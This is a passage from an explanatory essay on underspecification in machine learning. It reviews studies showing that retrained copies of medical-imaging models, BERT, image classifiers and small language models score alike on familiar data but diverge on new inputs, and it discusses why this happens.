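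Part of a model's advantage can also come from averaging several copies trained with different random seeds. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements ...*, predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital within 30 days. Averaging five copies of their neural network gave an AUC of 0.897, compared with 0.884 for a simple linear model that used the same health records. The mean AUC of the single copies was 0.891, so about half of the advantage came from averaging. Averaging five fits of the linear model did not improve its AUC.

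None of these studies quite shows underspecification in the sense used by D'Amour and colleagues. Sanchez and colleagues model variation in the ordinary held-out score, whereas the retinal copies had to agree on that score before the stress test. The one-point figure from Sanchez and colleagues also comes from studies with test sets of 16 to 188 cases. They expect less overall variation on larger test sets and call for a large experiment to find out. If they are right, they have overestimated the number of false claims in studies with larger test sets.

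### Larger studies on familiar data

For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical-imaging models. The main experiment covered five kinds of image and four architectures, with 50 copies of each combination that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. All the test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the study measures disagreement on familiar data and doesn't include a stress test.

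The proportion of images on which at least one of the 50 copies disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% to 50%.

The low figure comes from photographs of blood cells, which the models classified with about 99% accuracy. All 50 retrained models agreed on almost 99% of the images, which is very consistent. The high figure comes from breast ultrasound, with only 546 training images and 156 test images. An image counts if even one of the 50 models differs from the rest, so the high figure doesn't mean that two models typically disagree about half the patients.

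"Equally valid" is also a generous description of the ultrasound models. The test that Lockfisch and colleagues used treats two models as equal unless their error margins don't overlap. With 156 images, a model that is wrong 10% of the time can count as equal to one that is wrong 21% of the time, so some of the copies were probably just worse. The abdominal CT scans provide clearer evidence, with 8,825 test images. A more sensitive test could distinguish most copies of one architecture from the best copy, but the average copy was less than a percentage point behind it, so for practical purposes these copies fit equally well.

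More accurate models disagreed less. Replacing a small network with a larger one of the same family raised accuracy on ultrasound from 84.7% to 89.1% and increased the proportion of images on which all copies agreed by 12.8 percentage points. On the blood cells, CT scans and chest X-rays, the larger network was hardly more accurate and agreement hardly changed.

The study also tested having several copies vote on each case and referring it to a doctor unless they all agreed. This caught many errors that a single copy would have made. On some chest X-rays, however, every copy was wrong, and voting cannot reveal those errors.

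Models can agree on a yes-or-no diagnosis and still differ a good deal in the risk they predict. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) retrained a well-known chest X-ray model 50 times, using different random seeds that changed only the order of the training images. For a typical X-ray, the highest probability any copy gave for a finding was about 12 times the lowest. The overall AUC varied much less, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients against each other. Averaging the predictions of ten copies removed nearly 70% of the variation in individual predictions.

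The stability of the probabilities seems to depend on the pretrained model that engineers start from. *MVC-Bench* (2026) measures the calibration of medical models that combine images and text, using three seeds for each. Calibration barely changed between seeds for some pretrained models and changed considerably for others.

Tiny rounding errors during training can have the same effect as a new seed. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) tests FastSurfer, a neural network that divides brain scans into anatomical regions, by retraining it with very small random errors added to the arithmetic. The resulting models differed at least as much as repeated runs, with similar errors, of FreeSurfer, the conventional program that FastSurfer is meant to replace. Changing the seed produced a similar pattern of variation across the brain, which supports using seeds to stand in for other small changes in training,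 such as different hardware.

*Eddeep* (2026) describes a network that corrects distortions in MRI scans. Its developers trained one part of it with six seeds. One run took 47 passes through the data before it began to improve, while most of the others took between 4 and 12, but all six ended with nearly the same held-out error, varying by 0.44%. This suggests that training is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the network is underspecified, because the test of D'Amour and colleagues compares models that already have nearly equal held-out scores. The developers would have to run the six networks on scans from an unfamiliar scanner to find out.

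### New hospitals and new cameras

Researchers ran that kind of test in several studies published in October 2026. The closest to the original retinal experiment is *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. It describes a model trained on one collection of retinal photographs, APTOS, and tested on another, Messidor-2, using four seeds. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* describes a similar test of a model that outlines growths in the bowel, using five seeds and four collections of images.

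| Task and test data | Source | Average score | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy, APTOS | familiar | 0.882 | 0.009 |
| Retinopathy, Messidor-2 | new | 0.410 | 0.057 |
| Polyps, Kvasir-SEG | familiar | 0.915 | 0.005 |
| Polyps, CVC-ClinicDB | familiar | 0.918 | 0.006 |
| Polyps, CVC-ColonDB | new | 0.765 | 0.014 |
| Polyps, ETIS-LaribPolypDB | new | 0.744 | 0.020 |

The polyp scores are Dice coefficients. The retinopathy scores measure agreement with human graders and count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In both studies, the copies scored nearly the same on familiar images, but their scores differed clearly more on new ones. For retinopathy, the spread was about six times as large on new images as on familiar ones.

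The retinopathy study tested four copies of its model, trained with different seeds, on Messidor-2, which contains 457 images with retinopathy serious enough that the patient should see a specialist. The worst copy detected 16% of these images (about 73) and the best detected 35% (about 160). The study used the best copy for its main results, though nobody had selected it for that reason. If the researchers had stopped after that run, readers would have got too favourable an impression.

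Still, the larger problem was that all four copies did worse on Messidor-2. Their average score was 0.472 lower there than on the familiar images, a drop about eight times the spread between seeds on Messidor-2. The main copy detected 93% of the serious cases on familiar images, and none of the four came close to that on Messidor-2. Part of the loss may come from the threshold at which the model recommends a referral, which a clinic could adjust. But a new threshold can't fix the main copy's decline in ranking patients by risk, where its AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.795.

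The effect of the seed varies even within one set of scans. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems that outline brain tumours, using scans from African hospitals that were new to both. Changing the seed of one component changed the result for the tumour core as much as switching systems did, but for the whole tumour the seed mattered far less than the choice of system.

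## Are the differences real, and do they shrink in larger models?

Retraining an image classifier with a new random seed changes its ordinary test score slightly, mostly by chance. On new kinds of input, the retrained copies differ by more than chance can explain. Larger language models agree with each other more than small ones do on ordinary text, but the models compared were tiny by current standards, and there is less evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

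### Noise from a finite test set

A test set is only a sample. If a model trained with one random seed gets 9,430 of 10,000 test images right and a copy trained with another seed gets 9,460, the second may have been lucky with these images, and another 10,000 might put the first ahead. Perhaps all differences between seeds are of this kind, and the spread in scores comes only from testing on a limited number of images.

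In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) examined this objection using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Jordan ran the same small network with 60,000 different seeds for each of four lengths of training, including no training at all. After the longest training, 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

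To test whether the high-scoring runs were better models, Jordan split the test images in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Training thousands of copies and keeping the one with the highest score would therefore have gained almost nothing.

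Jordan explains this by suggesting that errors on different images are independent. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If these outcomes were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the rate predicted by independence by more than two percentage points.

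Each image then works like a biased coin that every training run flips afresh. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n the number of test images. If all errors are independent, the variance of the test score between runs is

chance variance = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Some copies may also be better than others. A better copy does well on many images at once, so its errors are not independent, and the scores vary more than the coin flips alone would make them. Jordan proves that the excess, slightly rescaled, is an unbiased estimate of the real variance, meaning the variance in accuracy that would remain with an unlimited supply of test images:

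real variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − chance variance).

For the fully trained networks, coin flips alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Subtracting the first variance from the second and taking the square root leaves a standard deviation of about 0.033 points for the real differences between networks. The real differences are much larger after short training. With four passes through the data, coin flips alone would give 0.22 points, the observed standard deviation was 0.56, and the same calculation leaves 0.52 for the real differences.

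The objection is right about ordinary test scores, at least for image classifiers that have finished training. But although the copies make about the same number of mistakes, they don't make them all on the same images. When Jordan trained pairs of networks with different seeds for 128 passes through the training data, the two networks in a pair disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 produced nearly as much disagreement, 5.14%.

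Some noise is unavoidable when copies disagree in this way. Earlier researchers had found that among images that 30% of training runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. For tasks with two categories, Jordan proves that this property makes the chance variance in test accuracy about equal to the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. The accuracy of a model that is wrong on 10% of 10,000 images should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.22 points between seeds, even if every copy is equally good. The formula fitted 511 two-category versions of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, so a developer can estimate the noise from one training run.

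Fully trained copies therefore have almost equal expected error, as the definition of underspecification requires. The important differences between them are on other inputs.

### Differences that remain after the correction

Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 classifier described earlier, on ImageNet. The table shows the real spread between copies, after subtracting the chance variance.

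| Test images | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, meant to match the originals) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and places) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 0.257 |

The real spread was more than seven times as large on sketches as on ordinary photographs. Noise can't explain this, because the formula has already removed it. But the spread on sketches was still only a quarter of a point. Among 50 copies, one would expect to find two that differ by more than a point on sketches, a difference few users would notice. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues tested on pixelated images varied about nine times as much.

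A rougher check is possible on HANS, where 100 copies of BERT scored from 0% to 66% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. HANS has an average of 1,000 sentence pairs per pattern. If a copy's true accuracy on a pattern is p, its score on 1,000 pairs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/1,000), which is 1.2 percentage points at the average accuracy of 19% and at most 1.6 at any accuracy. The scores of 100 equally accurate copies would typically span about 6 points, so chance in the choice of test sentences can't explain a range of 66. This result covers only sentences built from the same templates, and a copy that handles these swaps well might still do badly on swaps in natural text.

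The same reasoning supports the retinopathy result on Messidor-2. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points in the share of serious cases a copy detects, but the best and worst copies were 19 points apart.

### Can the ordinary score pick out the good run?

If some runs really are better on new inputs, their accuracy on familiar data might help an engineer find them without collecting new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data, and for many pairs of datasets the points lay almost exactly on a line.

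R² is the share of the variation in new-data accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Familiar data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected again in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
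| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The line is straight only on the probit scale, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. It also lies below equal accuracy, so models are generally less accurate on new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted such a line for CIFAR-10 and another re-collected version of it. By that fit, a model with 90% accuracy on the original test set should get about 81% on the new one, and a model with 95% should get about 88%. In several of these cases, changing a model's size, settings, amount of training data or length of training moved it along the line and hardly ever off it.

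The held-out score can predict performance on new data across different models and still be nearly useless for choosing among retrained copies of one model. The R² between scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 was 0.996 across the 219 different models that Miller and colleagues tested, but below 0.01 across the 1,000 copies of one model that Jordan tested.

The 219 models include weak and strong ones, so their accuracies vary widely, and the line accounts for nearly all of that variation. Jordan's copies have almost the same ordinary accuracy, so the line gives almost the same prediction for each of them. An engineer can therefore use such a line to choose an architecture but not a seed. Any differences between the copies on new images show up as scatter around the line. If the new-data accuracies of a varied set of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, even an R² of 0.99 leaves a standard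 deviation of 1 point around the line.

For ImageNet-V2 this hardly matters, because the seed changes so little. It matters much more for Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. The seed was only part of the reason, since the models also had different architectures and a good deal of variation remained when the researchers averaged ten runs of each.

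Miller and colleagues partly explain why the points form a line for some new data and scatter for others, using a simple mathematical model in which each category of data is a cloud. The line appears if the clouds in the new data have the same shape as the old ones, apart from their overall size. To test this, they added two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images themselves, and 0.44 when it varied equally in all directions. The second kind of noise pushes images in directions in which the training images barely vary, where the training data do little to constrain a model. This would fit underspecification well, although the mathematical model is much simpler than real photographs.

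### Checking for the line without labels

To find out whether a new hospital follows the line, an engineer needs correctly labelled images from it, and the labels are usually the expensive part. Baek and colleagues avoided the need for these labels by comparing models with each other. Two models agree on an image if they give the same answer, which an engineer can check without knowing the correct one.

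Researchers measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed on familiar and on new data, using more than 20 test datasets and hundreds of networks. When accuracy on new data rose linearly with accuracy on familiar data, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. On satellite images, for example, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Agreement didn't follow a linear trend when accuracy didn't, as on Camelyon17, where R² was 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement.

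A hospital could therefore run a varied set of networks on its own unlabelled images and check whether the networks' agreement on those images is linearly related to their agreement on the original test data. If it is, the hospital can use the line to estimate each network's accuracy on its images. In the cases that Baek and colleagues tested, these estimates were off by no more than 2 percentage points on average. If it isn't, ordinary test scores may be a poor guide to how accurate the networks will be at that hospital.

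The method relies on a pattern that Baek and colleagues observed but did not prove. Networks also agree when they make the same mistake, as the copies of BERT did on passive sentences, so agreement can be falsely reassuring.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared methods for predicting accuracy on new data, found a similar weakness. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups reflect a strong spurious correlation, a pattern that works on familiar data but misleads elsewhere, like the surgical ink around moles. They worked when the researchers instead divided a collection of images by category, which produces subgroups without such a correlation. There, the method based on agreement had a rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy of 0.68 to 0.92. Spurious correlations are a main reason to worry about new inputs, so the methods fail in some of the cases where engineers most need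 them.

### When a better ordinary score goes with a worse model

Higher accuracy on data like the training set can also go with lower accuracy on data that differs from it. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds per network. They recorded the results after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

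The original seed greatly affected accuracy at the new hospital, although accuracy at the familiar ones was similar across seeds. The seed for the last layer made little difference. But in almost all of the ten networks, more passes through the data slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

Teney and colleagues then plotted all ten networks together, using only the models that had completed all ten passes. The downward trends disappeared, and the points formed a nearly vertical line, with equal scores on familiar data and widely scattered scores on new data. Underspecification usually looks like this, but here the pattern hid a structural failure, in which training each network for longer made it worse for the new hospital. Researchers can easily miss this if they compare only fully trained models.

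The trend was clearer with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer together and penalises them for relying on the same features. These models covered a wider range of accuracies. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the familiar ones up to a point, then fell. Engineers commonly keep the model with the best held-out score, which here would be past that point. Teney and colleagues found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of the five other datasets.

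Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that so many studies found upward lines because of the test data they chose. They say many popular collections of new data leave out the harmful changes in spurious correlations that the collections are supposed to test for. For example, a model that relies on surgical ink will look fine at a new clinic where doctors use ink in the same way.

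Averaging can hide the problem too. Suppose a more accurate model gains 10 points on half the new images and loses 4 on the other half. It gains 3 points overall, so the line slopes upward even though the model does worse on half the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a program to search for such groups within widely used collections of new data. It found groups in which higher ordinary accuracy predicted lower accuracy on the group, and some of them made up more than half of the collection. A program that searches for exceptions will tend to find some, so these results are better evidence that such groups exist than of how often a user would meet them. But the images in each group had some content in common, which makes it less likely that the program merely picked out noise.

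*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares two ways of training text classifiers in nine settings, each with a misleading shortcut. One is ordinary training, and the other is invariant risk minimisation, which encourages a model to use only features that relate to the answer in the same way across several sets of training data. Ordinary training gave higher held-out accuracy in all nine settings, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but lower accuracy in all nine after the researchers reversed the shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

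Completely reversing a shortcut is about the harshest test possible, and few real changes will be that extreme. But anyone who picked a method by its held-out score would have picked the wrong one every time. In such cases, an engineer needs labelled examples from the new source or outside knowledge of which features to trust.

### Do runs converge as models grow?

Larger models usually fit their data better, which is a reason to expect them to agree more. Marx and colleagues proved a limit on how often two models can disagree, and that limit gets lower as the models' error rates fall. Similar logic applies to language models, which assign probabilities to the next word. If two models reproduced the probabilities of real text perfectly, their predictions on that text would be identical.

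Testing this takes many pretraining runs at several model sizes. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined the starting weights and the order of the training text. All the models trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a large collection of English documents, and the researchers saved each model at 154 points during training.

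Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to measure how far apart the copies were. Given the same preceding text, each copy assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between copies p and q is

KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)),

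where the sum runs over all possible next words w. It is zero if the copies give identical probabilities. If one gives "door" and "window" 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 positions in text the models had not trained on.

The copies did not simply get closer as training went on.

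| Training step | How the models predict | Distance between copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All words get nearly equal probability | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Common words get more, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | The preceding text begins to matter | Rises sharply |
| From 2,000 | Models make better use of earlier text | Slowly falls, faster in larger models |

The models' predictions of real text improved throughout training, even between steps 256 and 2,000, when the copies were becoming less alike. There are evidently many ways to begin using context, and each copy improved in its own way. In the larger models, the copies became more alike again in the long run as their fit improved. In the smallest models, they ended up about as different from each other as they had been at the start, before any of them had learned anything.

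The average also hides differences between words. The copies agreed well on common words and on grammatical words like "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they were further apart on rare words at the end of training than at the start. The copies begin fairly close because their starting weights give all words nearly equal probabilities, but each copy then learns something different about words it rarely sees.

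That is relevant to underspecification, because the training data provide the least guidance on rare words. But even rare words in the Pile are familiar data. Fehlauer and colleagues saw roughly the same phases on a test in which a model has to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, and the later phases also appeared in the MultiBERTs. They didn't test whether copies that agree on ordinary text also agree on something like HANS. Jordan's results with image classifiers are a reason for caution about assuming that they do, as are the 266 pretraining runs described earlier, which had the same held-out loss but generalised differently after fine-tuning.

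Van der Wal and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they measured agreement on multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were just starting to give better than random answers. By step 10,000 it had dropped to about 0.5, where it stayed. On questions with four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two copies choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

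Average accuracy, by contrast, was consistent across seeds at each size. The two studies use the same models, but κ depends only on the answers the models choose, while the KL divergence depends on all the probabilities they assign. The probabilities can therefore become more similar across copies without the copies choosing the same answer more often.

Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy. Both used the largest model size and had sudden jumps in training loss. These jumps are visible during training, so a developer would have had reason to discard those runs without any stress test. The copies also varied considerably on tests of gender bias, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are too small and unreliable to show real differences between the models, so the noise objection may well be right here.

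Size alone doesn't make training consistent, and in one clear case from fine-tuning, the larger model varied more. Jordan fine-tuned the standard BERT and BERT-large, which has about three times as many weights, 1,000 times each to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. After the correction for chance, the standard deviation across runs was 0.21 points for the standard model and 2.08 for the large one. The dataset has only 3,668 training examples, and Jordan treats the BERT-large result as a case of unstable training. Other researchers have suggested remedies, such as training for longer in smaller steps. Most of this variation shows up in ordinary scores, so a developer can see it and keep a good run.

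The largest of the PolyPythias has about a thousandth as many weights as the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another group trained ten models of 7 billion weights from different seeds but has not made them public. We can only guess whether the slow convergence on ordinary text continues at the sizes companies now use, and we have even weaker evidence about rare or unfamiliar inputs.

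### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Disagreement doesn't have to fall gradually as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models of many sizes to add numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, some runs had learned to handle the longer numbers and others mostly hadn't, with few in between.

With two such groups, a larger model could produce a wider spread. In an invented example, successful runs score 90% and failed ones 10%. The standard deviation between runs is 24 points if one run in ten succeeds, 40 if half do, and 24 if nine in ten do. If success became more common as models grew, the spread would first rise and then fall, and a study of three or four sizes might find either an increase or a decrease.

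This also affects how we read charts of ability against model size, which often show one run per size. The researchers drew such charts for different seeds on the addition task. For some seeds, the ability appeared suddenly at a certain size, which people often take as a sign that large models gain new abilities abruptly. For others, it grew smoothly. A sudden jump can occur simply because the run at one size landed in the low group and the run at the next size in the high one.

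## Why do models that fit equally well come apart on new inputs?

Training data usually don't determine every part of a model, so accidents such as the starting weights determine the rest. The effect is easiest to see in a model with only two weights. In large networks, researchers have traced differences between training runs to where the runs end up on the loss surface and to how the trained networks represent inputs internally. Networks also share a strong bias towards simple functions, which rules out nearly all the solutions that fit the data but still leaves more than one.

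### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model predicts a number from two features, x₁ and x₂, using the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example the two features have the same value x, and the correct answer is 2x. The prediction is then (w₁ + w₂)x, so the model fits perfectly whenever its weights add up to 2. All models that fit perfectly also make the same predictions on held-out data from the same source, because the features are equal there too.

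Gradient descent, the basic method behind most optimisers, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the slope of the error. For the squared error on one example, the slope is the same for both weights:

slope = 2x²(w₁ + w₂ − 2).

Every step therefore adds the same amount to w₁ as to w₂. Their sum moves towards 2, but their difference never changes.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 1) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
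|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.8) | (1.8, 0.2) | 2 | 1.8 |
| (−0.8, 0.8) | (0.2, 1.8) | 2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly, but when the two features differ, the first model's prediction is nine times the second's. Even a million more examples with equal features would not narrow the choice of weights, but one example with unequal features would determine both.

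The same thing happens in linear models with any number of features. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that each step of gradient descent is a combination of training inputs, so the weights can't move in a direction that those inputs don't cover. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that gradient descent on such a model ends at whichever perfect fit is closest to the starting point. The order of the examples doesn't affect where it ends, so in this simple case the differences between training runs come only from the starting weights.

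An engineer could make the runs agree by starting them all near zero, since they would then all end near (1, 1). A penalty on large weights would have a similar effect, because it shrinks the difference between the weights during training. But the runs might then all be wrong in the same way. If the second feature has no real connection with the answer, the correct weights are (2, 0), and every run will predict about 1 for the input (1, 0) instead of 2.

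### Wide networks with the same error

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes a mathematical analysis of a similar problem in a neural network with one hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, many settings of the second layer fit the data perfectly. The analysis uses the setting with the smallest weights, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. Because this rule is the same for every such network, any differences between two networks trained on the same data come only from their random first layers.

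D'Amour and colleagues let the number of units, examples and input dimensions all grow towards infinity in fixed proportions. In this limit, any two of these networks have indistinguishable error on ordinary data, but their predictions are about as unrelated as that error allows. Adding the same small shift to every input can then roughly triple the first network's error while hardly affecting the second's. This happens even though the correct answer is a simple linear function of the inputs.

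The shift is a worst case, calculated from the first network's random weights. Natural changes, such as a hospital buying a new camera, aren't chosen to harm a particular network, so we can't infer much from the result about how often they do this much harm. The result also doesn't make the second network better, because a different shift would triple its error without harming the first. Each network is vulnerable to shifts in its own direction, which can't be identified from its ordinary error.

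### Separate regions of the loss surface

The hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT all started from the same pretrained weights, so they had much more in common than two randomly initialized networks. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the copies had ended in different low points of the loss surface, but they didn't examine the surface. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined it for the same copies in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*.

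Their method is to mix the weights of two models, A and B:

mixture = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B).

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line across the loss surface from B to A. The two models lie in the same basin if the loss stays low the whole way, but a barrier separates them if it rises in between.

Juneja and colleagues took the five copies that did best and the five that did worst on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap is misleading. Mixtures of two good copies or two bad copies kept a low loss, but mixtures of a good copy and a bad one tended to have a higher loss. The researchers measured this loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, so how well a copy mixed with the others on familiar data gave information about its behaviour on kinds of sentences that MNLI hardly contains.

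They then measured the barriers between all the copies and sorted the copies into two clusters. A copy's cluster predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of its low point did. (Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises around a model, and some researchers believe that flatter low points go with better generalisation.)

Neither cluster is simply better than the other, because copies that avoided the lexical-overlap shortcut tended to use the constituent shortcut, and vice versa. The larger cluster relied on rules that require some knowledge of sentence structure, such as accepting any complete clause from the premise as entailed. The smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. Both strategies work on MNLI, but they fail on different sentences.

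More training would not have brought the copies together. Juneja and colleagues tracked copies of BERT as they learned to tell whether two questions on Quora mean the same thing. Later in training, some copies near the boundary between the clusters moved into the better one, but those well inside either cluster moved further into it.

The two clusters of MNLI copies also had somewhat different held-out scores, so the barriers may partly reflect this difference in ordinary performance. Copies near the boundary between the clusters behave a little like those on the other side. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, very few copies fell outside the main cluster.

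Image classifiers seem to be different. Earlier studies found that separate training runs end in the same basin, after accounting for the fact that units doing the same job may be in different positions in each network. If this is true of the ImageNet copies described earlier, whose scores varied on sketches and pixelated photographs, then models can behave differently on new inputs even without a barrier between them.

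### Luck in pretraining

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park investigate what a lucky pretraining run has that an unlucky one lacks. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each with a position on a map, so that they knew the right answer to every question. The models receive none of these positions, only a code for each city and statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. A model that infers the cities' positions can answer all questions about these distances from one internal map.

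The researchers pretrained 278 small Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on seven kinds of geometric statement. Only the starting weights and the order of the data differed. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

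The final pretraining losses of all 278 models fell within a 5% band, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A model that always gave the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park set a cautious threshold of 0.205 for real generalisation. Only 62 models passed it, and three of those scored 0.40 or more.

Most of the models that failed to generalise had still learned the task well. The median accuracy on new questions within one group was 0.89, and models that never generalised could score as high there as models that did. Choosing by pretraining loss would not have helped much either. Models with lower loss tended to generalise somewhat better (a correlation of −0.41), but the 27 with the lowest loss included only two of the best 15, about as many as a random pick of 27 would.

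The earlier estimate that the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance came from seven models that the researchers picked to cover the range from bad to excellent, which makes the share look larger. When they repeated the test with 43 randomly chosen models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the share was 73.6%. The pretraining seed still mattered more than the fine-tuning seed, but a model near the threshold could score above or below it depending on the fine-tuning seed. One such model's scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.31.

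A seed's score seems to depend on the combination of its starting weights and data order, whereas data order has no effect in the two-feature model. When the researchers combined the best seed's starting weights with other data orders, the average score was only 0.15. Combining its data order with other starting weights did little better, at 0.18. The best new combination scored 0.36, more than either of the seeds it came from, though each combination was pretrained only once.

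### Supplying and copying representations

Yang and Park suspected that the lucky models had formed a better representation of the cities, meaning the pattern of numbers passed between the network's layers when it reads a city's code. To test whether a good representation is enough, they fed each city's true coordinates into the network during pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The improvement therefore came from the correct geometry, not from giving each city a clear label.

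This test shows what a perfect map can do, but its networks were given the map instead of learning one. The next test used only what a network had learned. The researchers took one of the three best models as a source and two poor models as recipients. They continued pretraining each recipient with an added penalty on the difference between its representation and the source's, and kept the penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same recipients to match the source's behaviour, meaning the probabilities it gives to each possible next character.

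| What the recipient copied | Recipient A | Recipient B | Recipient pretrained on separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| The source's behaviour | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| The source's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Copying behaviour made the recipients' outputs more like the source's but didn't help with the new task. Two models can give nearly the same answers on everything in the pretraining text and still differ in how easily they extend to something new, because they can base those answers on different things. The two credit-scoring models mentioned earlier, which agreed on every applicant for different reasons, are a simple example.

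The last column is the closest to the epidemic example. The researchers pretrained these models without any statement that relates a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. Each model can then form two good maps, but the data do little to determine where one lies relative to the other. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from such models passed the threshold. The researchers then supplied the missing statements after pretraining, but none of 25 further runs passed either, although the same data would have settled the maps' relative position during pretraining. Copying the representation of a model that had learned from mixed statements did join the maps, even though the fine-tuning examples still never mixed the two groups of cities.

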